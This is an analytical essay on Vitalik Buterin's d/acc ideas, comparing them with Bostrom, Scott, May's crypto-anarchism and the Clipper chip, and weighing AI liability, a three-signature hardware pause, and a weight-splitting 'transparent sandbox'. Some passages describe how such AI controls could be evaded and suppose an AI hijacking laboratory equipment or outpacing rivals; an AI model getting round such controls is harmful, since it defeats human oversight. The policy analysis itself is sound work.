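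The historical examples are weaker than Buterin makes them sound. Scott argued that many people moved into the Zomian hills to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. To stay out of reach, they grew root crops, which soldiers found hard to seize, and kept their groups small and mobile. Their freedom therefore depended on their own choices as well as on the mountains. The historian Victor Lieberman doubted Scott's explanation, noting that highland peoples in Borneo lived in similar ways without a powerful lowland state to flee from.

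Scott also thought open country could be a refuge. The Cossacks, many of them runaway serfs, settled on the steppe frontier. Mongolia has held competitive elections since 1990.

The French conquered Switzerland in 1798 despite its mountains and replaced the cantons' self-government with a centralized republic that lasted five years. Most Swiss people live on the lower plateau, so the army's plan during the Second World War to fall back to the Alps would have left most of the population outside its main defenses.

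The case for islands has a more convincing mechanism. Early in the twentieth century, the German historian Otto Hintze argued that countries with exposed land borders needed large standing armies, which kings could also use against their own parliaments, while England was protected by the sea and needed a smaller army. The political scientist Thomas Ertman objected in 1997 that Poland and Hungary had exposed borders and powerful assemblies, and he put more weight on how local government had developed. But Poland fits Buterin's claim rather well, because it developed a relatively free government without natural defenses and then lost it when its neighbors divided the whole country among themselves in the late eighteenth century.

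Easy defense therefore seems to help free governments survive much more than it helps create them. Japan's military came to dominate its government in the 1930s even though the country was an island nation, and Britain used its naval security to rule people overseas who had not consented to it. Helping free governments survive is enough for d/acc, provided its supporters don't expect defensive technologies such as air filters to make dictatorships democratic.

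Buterin's second step has good historical support, although some of it is discouraging. Scott ends his account of Zomia around 1950, because roads, telephones and aircraft then let governments reach the hills. If technology can remove the protection that mountains gave, perhaps it can also create protection of that kind. Buterin still describes this protection in geographic terms. Bankless (2026), a cryptocurrency news outlet, quotes his aim of creating "digital islands of stability in a chaotic era". *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the same goal as "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom. A sanctuary can protect people well from an oppressive ruler, but they can carry a virus into it.

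### Weapons, castles and bunkers

*The Technology of Liberalism* describes d/acc's aim as building tools that enforce boundaries between people, on the view that technology will soon supply plenty of raw power anyway. Locks and encryption are both tools of this kind. The essay acknowledges that this kind of freedom still needs someone to enforce people's rights, and that whoever does so becomes a target for everyone who wants power.

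The essay also draws on a paper by MacInnes and colleagues that gives another explanation of why some societies are freer. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful, and rulers who needed many soldiers had to share more power. Armored knights concentrated power again, and cheap firearms spread it. On this account, ordinary people did well when rulers needed them, whether or not defense was easy.

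One reader of the essay went further, arguing that the spread of *offensive* power protects people. In this view, democracy arose because peasants could easily learn to shoot knights. The reader added that defense can also protect bad things. This is a serious objection to d/acc, because a ruler whom nobody can hurt has less reason to be considerate. Muskets in every house may restrain a king, but if offensive power keeps spreading, the result is Bostrom's easy bomb, and a nuclear weapon in every house would destroy the city.

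Buterin knows that defense can serve tyrants. In 2025 he wrote that he wanted defense like Switzerland's and Zomia's, not like "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle protected the lord from both his enemies and his peasants. In the twentieth century Enver Hoxha's Albania had mountains and more than 100,000 concrete bunkers, and it was one of the harshest dictatorships in Europe.

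D/acc's requirement that technology be decentralized is supposed to exclude castles, and for some technologies it does. An air filter protects a dictator's subjects as well as the dictator, and gives him no new power over them. A national missile shield is more like a castle, because one government controls it and can more easily ignore foreign pressure. Buterin is wary of military technology for a related reason. He thinks enthusiasm for it depends on believing that the dominant power will reliably be one of the good guys.

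### When the defense is incomplete or missing

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin imagined a virus that kills 45 percent of the people it infects, with each case infecting 18 others. He thought filters and ultraviolet lamps could plausibly cut that number to nine or fewer. In the 2025 essay, he tells a story set in 2042 in which a milder virus dies out partly because 60 percent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive.

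His two scenarios can be combined. Suppose filters cut the worst virus's rate to nine, and 60 percent of people avoid both catching and spreading it. Each case still infects 9 × 0.4, or 3.6, others, so the epidemic keeps growing, but far more slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, 100 cases lead to about 220,000 new ones in the sixth round, a month later. At the original rate, the same arithmetic gives 3.4 billion. Buterin hopes a future vaccine would reach people in roughly a month. Incomplete defenses could therefore turn a civilization-ending plague into a terrible but limited one, as long as the vaccine works and arrives on time.

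Filters work from the first day of an outbreak, but only in buildings that already have them, and Buterin complained in 2024 that governments were neglecting measures that would cost "maybe at most $5 billion" and require no coercion. The freedom tag would also have to be in place before an attack, and at $140 per person it would cost about $1 trillion a year. On biology, then, Buterin has the stronger argument about what to build first.

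If a black ball like the easy bomb exists, d/acc has no comparable defense against it. Filters can't stop a nuclear blast, and leaving the cities would only reduce the number of deaths from each one. Bostrom writes that differential development can't by itself solve a problem in which destruction keeps its advantage permanently. Buterin has argued that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal, because stronger defenses elsewhere can compensate, but secure software wouldn't protect a city that anyone could blow up. He also admitted in the interview that he didn't know how to defend against an attacker who moved beyond biology to advanced nanotechnology.

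Even so, defenses can reduce the demand for surveillance. *The Technology of Liberalism* warns that unless people build broad protection against pandemics, someone will eventually use the threat as an excuse to centralize power on a massive scale. Bostrom's own prediction about public opinion after the first attacks supports this warning. People who fear the freedom tag therefore have a strong reason to pay for air filters now.

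### Detection without a watcher

Monitoring can be narrower than the freedom tag, and Buterin concedes that narrower monitoring worked for nuclear weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that the world had created "pretty intrusive infrastructure" to control them, that it stayed tightly focused on them, and that this "ended up working out really well". Inspectors had a clear target because enriching uranium takes large and unusual equipment. Buterin doubts that advanced AI offers such a clear target.

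The Foresight Institute worked on a broader compromise. Its book *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, contains the chapter on multipolar active shields. The book proposes that many independent groups defend themselves without appointing one world authority. They would cooperate voluntarily, using cryptography to help them make and keep agreements. Peterson had earlier promoted open-source sensing, the idea that the public should be able to inspect the design of security sensors. Anyone could then check that a device built to find a chemical weapon wasn't also recording conversations. A network of independent groups wouldn't rely on a single watcher, but its members would still have to agree on what to do when one of them found a threat.

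The book combines much the same ideas as d/acc and came out a year earlier, so it could have influenced Buterin. But he does not credit Foresight where he explains the sources of d/acc. The two most likely resemble each other because they draw on the same earlier thinkers, not because Buterin borrowed from the book. Peterson co-founded Foresight with Drexler, and Miller is one of the people Szabo credited in his essay on trusted third parties.

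Bostrom suggests what he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before a surveillance system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Buterin's plan for AI chips that need weekly signatures from three international bodies also divides control, though he doesn't attribute the idea to Bostrom.

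Some systems already find threats while revealing very little about people. SecureDNA, a non-profit, screens orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. The customer's software scrambles short stretches of the order before sending them, much as Chaum's customer blinded a banknote, and the servers compare them with a scrambled list. The scrambling hides the order from the servers and the list of hazards from the customer. The method works only if DNA manufacturers use it, and it works best on known dangers.

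During Covid, Apple and Google built a warning system in which phones exchanged random numbers over Bluetooth. People who tested positive could publish their phones' numbers, and other phones checked for matches, so no central database recorded who had met whom. Epidemiologists estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented about 300,000 to 600,000 cases in its first three months. In Buterin's 2042 story, thousands of people would similarly share readings from air testers, protected by zero-knowledge proofs and by differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

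These systems succeed because they look for something specific, such as a gene sequence, or because the people involved want to help. Somebody assembling Bostrom's bomb would provide no such specific sign and wouldn't want to help. The only evidence would be a person handling glass, metal and a battery, which software couldn't detect without monitoring people's everyday lives. Cryptography could limit who saw the recordings, but the cameras would still have to be there. Testing sewage for viruses avoids monitoring individuals because each sample contains traces from thousands of people, but it can't detect a virus until it is already spreading.

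## Crypto-anarchism and the acceptance of government

Bostrom feared that governments would be too weak to protect civilization from future technology. In 1988 Timothy May predicted that cryptography would make governments much weaker, and he welcomed the change. Buterin uses many of the tools that May's movement promoted, but he wants courts to make people pay for damage their AI does. If that isn't enough, he would let international bodies shut down most of the world's AI chips for a year or two.

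### What May predicted and what he wanted

May modeled *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* on the *Communist Manifesto*, from the specter in its first line to the call to arise in its last. He reprinted it in 1994 in the "Cyphernomicon", his enormous guide to the cypherpunks' ideas. There May explains that he wrote it quickly and chose the style "for ironic reasons", but is still proud of having foreseen anonymous messaging and systems based on reputation. The argument runs roughly like this:

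1. Encryption will let people trade under names that nobody can link to their legal identities.
2. A government can't tax or regulate a deal if it can't find out who made it.
3. The tools will be cheap and widespread, so governments won't be able to stop them.
4. Much of economic life will therefore escape government control.
5. This is good on balance, even though criminals will benefit too.

Steps 1 to 4 are a forecast and step 5 is a value judgment, so a person can accept the forecast and still dread the result. Scott Alexander took roughly this position when he predicted that civilization would come to regret untraceable markets.

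May expected reputation to perform many of the functions of courts. Nobody can jail a cheat whose real name is unknown, but customers can stop dealing with the pseudonym. This threat deters cheating only while the pseudonym is worth more than the proceeds. If it earns its owner $1,000 a month and the owner plans to trade for two more years, stealing anything over $24,000 pays. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, an anonymous drug market, disappeared with about $12 million of their customers' bitcoin.

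The manifesto barely argues for the value judgment. It compares cryptography to printing, which weakened the medieval guilds, and to wire clippers that will cut the fences around intellectual property. Both comparisons suggest that an invention can shift power, but not that the new distribution of power will be better.

In a 1994 essay, "Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities", May argued that governments had killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century and that he could hardly imagine online contract killings coming close. But his comparison counts the crimes of the worst governments and leaves out the lives that ordinary ones save. Encryption also wouldn't have stopped the worst governments, since Stalin's officials seized grain, which encryption can't protect. May also assumed that private killers work on a small scale. If a few people could release an engineered virus,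 someone who shares his fear of the state might still want a government.

Other cypherpunks didn't accept all of May's crypto-anarchism. Eric Hughes agreed that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a country's borders and its capacity for violence. But his manifesto defends privacy as necessary for an open society and doesn't mention abolishing taxes or the state, though this doesn't prove that he disagreed with May. David Chaum's digital cash hid who was paying, but the bank could see how much each shop deposited, so a tax office could still check the shop's income. Wei Dai began his 1998 proposal for digital money by saying that May's crypto-anarchy fascinated him, but later recalled that he had become somewhat disillusioned with the idea by the time he finished writing.

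### The forecast in 2026

Governments can still collect taxes. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax revenue averaged a little over 30 percent of GDP around 1990 and about 34 percent in 2024. Most of this money comes from sources that encryption doesn't hide. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 from a hospital, which reports her wages, and $3,000 from designs she sells online for an untraceable coin. If she hides every coin, the tax office still sees more than 95 percent of her income.

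She also has to spend the coins. Few landlords accept them, so she will probably sell them on an exchange that has checked her passport. In early 2026 American exchanges began reporting customers' sales to the tax authorities on a new form. The European Union and dozens of other governments started collecting similar records that January under an OECD standard, and will begin swapping them in 2027. Mexico makes registered platforms keep their records for ten years. The reporting has gaps. In 2025 the US Congress repealed a rule that would have extended it to decentralized exchanges, which run on smart contracts.

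Public ledgers help investigators too. If one payment draws 1 bitcoin from address A and 2 from address B, the payer needed the private keys to both, so A and B probably belong to the same person. If an exchange has a passport on file for the owner of B, investigators have a likely name for A, and can repeat the process with every payment A has made. (Some wallets combine strangers' payments to defeat this method.) In 2022 US agents seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, of the roughly 120,000 that a hacker had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016.

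The market closest to the one May imagined was Silk Road, where people sold drugs for bitcoin from 2011. The FBI arrested its founder, Ross Ulbricht, in 2013. An investigator had found an early advertisement for the site, posted by a forum user who gave Ulbricht's email address in another post. The "True Names" in May's manifesto come from a 1981 novella by Vernor Vinge, in which hackers hide their legal names because anyone who learns a hacker's name gains power over that hacker. Vinge's hero is caught near the start. May, who later wrote an essay for a book about the novella, said less than Vinge about how easily people reveal their identities.

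In *Fireside Friday, February 4, 2022*, the historian Bret Devereaux argues that governments can exert power over cryptocurrency through the companies and buildings it relies on. He notes that ConsenSys, which runs the popular wallet MetaMask, is headquartered in New York, where the US government could force it to hand over information about its users. He compares the internet to the Mediterranean of the late second century BC, where pirates flourished after Rome had removed every rival navy. Pompey later suppressed them in a few months, largely by taking their bases on land.

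This explains well why step 4 hasn't followed from step 1, but it has limits. ConsenSys could reveal who owns a wallet but doesn't hold the keys, so it couldn't hand over the coins. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power but recovered within months as miners moved abroad. Tracing money is also easier than getting it back. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and investigators traced much of it but couldn't recover it.

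May correctly predicted that the tools would survive and that criminals would use them, but at least so far, they have put less of ordinary life out of governments' reach than he expected. His forecast could become more accurate if more people earned and spent digital money without converting it to ordinary currency, which is why governments concentrate on exchanges. From July 2027, EU rules will bar exchanges from handling coins designed to hide transactions, such as Monero.

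### A more pragmatic libertarian

In 2023 Buterin described d/acc as a more pragmatic kind of techno-libertarianism. It would accept government intervention now, at least where changing the culture wasn't enough, to prevent "much worse un-freedom tomorrow". May's argument doesn't include this tradeoff, because he treats each loss of government power as a gain in freedom. Buterin thinks a government that does too little can leave people facing an AI catastrophe or a dictator who promises to protect them from one.

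A libertarian might answer that no one will dominate if everybody has a powerful AI. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he understood the appeal of this "polytheistic" vision but doubted it would last. If two AIs both double in ability every year, one that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But if greater ability also makes an AI improve faster, the lead grows. In the worst case, one developer finds a breakthrough that multiplies its computing power by a hundred and uses that power to find the next breakthroughs before anyone else.

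He also doubted that people would trust a single group with the technology. In all nine of his polls from November 2023, respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whether by a company, a government or a multinational body. He concluded that people resist licensing schemes because these would reserve AI for a favored few. He wondered whether banning the most advanced research and requiring everything else to be open source might be more popular.

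The nine results are less impressive than they look, partly because many of the same followers may have answered each poll. If the polls had been independent coin tosses, delay would have won all nine only once in 512 tries. The question also offered only two options, so nobody could vote for letting AI develop freely. Most importantly, respondents weren't told who would enforce the delay. A worldwide ten-year halt would need some authority to enforce it, and respondents who rejected a multinational monopoly might have disliked a multinational police force just as much.

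### Making people pay for the damage

In January 2025 Buterin considered what governments should do if superintelligence might be only about five years away. He was wary of detailed rules because they become outdated. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

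He therefore preferred liability, which lets people sue whoever caused the harm and doesn't require lawmakers to guess what the next model will look like. He considered four groups who might have to pay.

- **Users** decide what the AI does, so he thought they had the best reason to be careful. Making them liable would encourage AI that keeps checking what its user wants, which he compares to a "mecha suit" for the mind, rather than AI that acts alone.
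- **Deployers**, who offer an AI as a service, usually have more money than their users and can refuse dangerous requests.
- **Developers** can make the model itself safer. He suggests that the law might ask more of those who keep control of their models than of those who give it up by publishing them.
- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would pay if an AI broke into their computers or laboratory machines and used them to cause a catastrophe. Buterin thought this idea underexplored and especially suited to d/acc, because it would reward people everywhere for securing their equipment.

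An example shows how the last proposal would work, and where it would fail. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 percent chance each year of an AI hijacking its DNA synthesizer and causing $100 million of harm. Better security would cost $50,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1 percent. If the laboratory had to pay for the harm, the security would reduce its average losses by $900,000 a year, so the laboratory would buy it. But a laboratory that owned only $2 million could lose no more than that. The security would save it only $18,000 a year on average, so it would do better to skip the security and risk bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with enough money to pay for the harm would want the security in place before covering the laboratory.

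Buterin recognizes this problem with users, who may be poor or anonymous, but replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so companies would still want to sell products that don't get their customers sued. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but it doesn't help with the worst ones, since nobody can collect damages after human extinction. He also concedes that liability doesn't solve the problem of militaries that are above the law.

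Liability is also hard to reconcile with May's politics. A court has to know whom to punish, and May wanted people to make contracts without anyone learning their names. Buterin tries to limit the conflict by placing liability close to the user. He fears that developers who were liable for every misuse would close their source code, demand identity documents and watch their customers.

### Three signatures a week

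Buterin wrote that if he became convinced liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. This would happen at a critical moment, such as if a nearly superintelligent AI started doing things that risked a catastrophe. He thought people could achieve as much in a year of working as if in wartime as in a century of complacency.

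One version of his plan relies on a tamper-resistant chip built into industrial AI hardware. It could work as follows:

1. The factory stores the public keys of three international bodies in every chip. At least one of the bodies must have no ties to a military.
2. Each week, all three bodies sign a message that says, in effect, "AI hardware may run this week".
3. Each machine downloads the message and checks the three signatures.
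4. If any signature is missing, the machine stops.

The message doesn't specify a device or owner, so a signature that allows one machine to run allows all of them. To stop the bodies from secretly passing a signed message to a favored army, Buterin suggests that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone else could copy them. He contrasts this with export controls, which are based on the assumption that one side is trustworthy, and with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits.

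The machines need every body's signature, so any one body can stop them. The table compares this rule with two alternatives. It assumes that each body wrongly refuses to sign in 1 percent of weeks, that each has a 50 percent chance of refusing when there is a real danger, and that the bodies decide independently.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a mistaken shutdown within a year | Chance of stopping for a real danger |
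|---|---|---|
| All three | 79% | 87.5% |
| Any two | 1.5% | 50% |
| Any one | 0.005% | 12.5% |

Of these rules, Buterin's is the most reliable at stopping the chips but also the most prone to false alarms. More reliable bodies would help, but even if each failed in only one week out of a thousand, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 14 percent a year. Letting the chips run for a month after the last valid message would give the bodies time to correct an error, but it would also let a dangerous AI run for an extra month.

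A government that captured one body could switch off its rivals' machines only by switching off its own, which guards against using the scheme to win a race. But a country far behind in AI would lose less from a shutdown than the leaders would, so it could threaten one to extract concessions. Restarting requires all three bodies to agree, so a pause that everyone expected to last a year could continue for as long as one of them held out. Buterin's outline has no automatic end date. Adding one would limit this power, but a developer who wanted to ignore the danger could then wait for the pause to end.

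Buterin says that being able to stop the machines would do developers little harm, which seems right, but actually stopping them would interrupt every hospital and business that relied on AI in data centers. It would also take computing power away from people testing safety methods or using AI to find security flaws, who would need some of the remaining 1 to 10 percent.

### Evasion and the factories

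The lock would cover only new hardware. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year and every new industrial chip has a lock from a certain date. If we ignore consumer devices and old machines that wear out, locked chips would provide 90 percent of the total after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6 years. Governments would therefore have to act years before the emergency, and almost at once if superintelligence is five years away.

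Owners might also break the locks. In 2025 researchers defeated the protections on Intel and AMD server chips with a device that cost about $50. Hiding thousands of altered machines in a data center would be harder than altering one in a laboratory, which is why Buterin wants random inspections. If the bodies used elliptic curves, someone might also find a way to forge their signatures. The machines could then keep running through a pause, and replacing keys built into millions of chips would take a long time.

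Better algorithms would make the hardware pause less effective even if everyone complied. If each year they halve the computing power a task needs, after 3.3 years a tenth of the machines can do what all of them did. Buterin expects anything possible on a supercomputer to be possible on a laptop about five years later. He therefore calls liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", and wants to use the time to build defenses against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation.

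Manufacturing would be the hardest part to enforce. A few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips, so a small group of governments could impose the lock on most of the supply. But China, or any military with access to a factory, could still make chips without locks. Mathematics can guarantee that a message for one locked chip works on all of them, but installing the locks depends on governments. Before the three bodies had any power, the leading countries would have to agree to a treaty and let inspectors into their factories. That comes close to the global governance Bostrom thought a vulnerable world might need, though it would cover one industry rather than everyone's daily life.

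### The Clipper chip

The cypherpunks had campaigned against a government chip before. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Two agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and officers with legal authority could ask for both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and disable police access. Hardly anyone bought phones with the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

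Someone who opposed Clipper has good reasons to oppose Buterin's chip. Distant officials, rather than its owner, would control it, and splitting the power among several bodies didn't make Clipper acceptable. A later government could also extend the lock to personal computers. Buterin answers that the nuisance of going online every week would discourage this, but phones and games consoles already go online every day, and most owners don't notice. A law limiting the lock to data centers would be better protection, though it would depend on legislators rather than cryptography.

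Clipper let officials pick out a person and listen to them, whereas Buterin's chip would reveal nothing about what anyone was computing. Officials also couldn't use it against one dissident or one company. The chip would restrict the officials' own machines too, including the military ones that ordinary laws tend to exempt. John Gilmore wanted guarantees from physics and mathematics rather than from laws, and with Buterin's chip, mathematics would limit how governments could use a power the law had given them. May had listed "tamper-proof boxes" among the tools that would bring about crypto-anarchy.

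The scheme therefore uses a cypherpunk method, but it is incompatible with May's aim of crypto-anarchism because it needs governments strong enough to control chip factories. It is easier to reconcile with the views of Hughes, who objected to regulating cryptography but not to regulation in general, although he would have had reason to worry about who controlled the keys.

### Buterin's later views

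Buterin has since become more explicit that governments are one danger among several. In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", he worried about big business, big government and the "big mob". He wanted governments to spread technology and control more widely, citing as one example the EU's rule that phones must share a common charging port. May didn't consider using the state to break up private power in this way.

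In 2026 Buterin often argued against letting the strongest companies or countries define safety. MEXC reports his view that leading companies such as Anthropic can't dictate which safety measures are suitable, because the strongest would then write the rules. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on large new data centers, Buterin disputed that the United States was trapped in an AI arms race with China, according to MEXC. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he also feared large political campaigns for safety could provoke a worldwide backlash. He still backed slowing the race to build AI data centers, as Francis (2026) reported in November in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

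His fullest recent statement is a reply to Scott Alexander from 28 November. Some critics of the AI companies tell worried employees to "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA), which means resigning and explaining why in public. Alexander objected because he wanted to preserve a fallback called Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would build the longest lead they could, pause just before AI became truly dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Alexander still supports a global pause as the better plan, so the two sides are closer than they may appear.

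Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, claims only "medium confidence" but firmly rejects Plan C. He thinks it is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He says that Alexander has been one of his heroes since his teens, and that Alexander's essays on ethics became a cornerstone of his own philosophy. He acknowledges a greater debt to Alexander here than in any of the evidence from before 2023, but he wrote this three years after proposing d/acc.

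The essay he discusses most, "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", recommends "asymmetric weapons", which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Alexander's example was logical argument, whereas a punch hits equally hard whether or not the person throwing it is right. Buterin had described d/acc in similar terms in 2025, as building tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. A lead in AI isn't asymmetric, because it would be just as useful to a tyrant. The hardware pause comes closer, since whoever uses it has to stop too, but it isn't fully asymmetric because a country with little to lose could use it for bad reasons as easily as a careful one could for good reasons.

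Buterin also fears that Plan C would make safety-minded companies distrust one another. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he expects each to treat a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even if all of them mean well. He adds that the companies' plans for sharing the wealth focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim.

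His alternatives include a "transparent sandbox", in which several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. No single organization could control all the weights. If running the model required every part, any jurisdiction could stop it by withholding its share, much as any of the three bodies could stop the chips.

He also has sympathy for companies that publish their weights, and EconoTimes lists public access to models among his proposals, because it would weaken closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools. Published weights can't have a safeguard of this kind, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The two proposals can coexist if the most dangerous models stay in the sandbox and the rest are open to everyone. Somebody would then have to decide which models were too dangerous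 to publish and make companies in every country comply.
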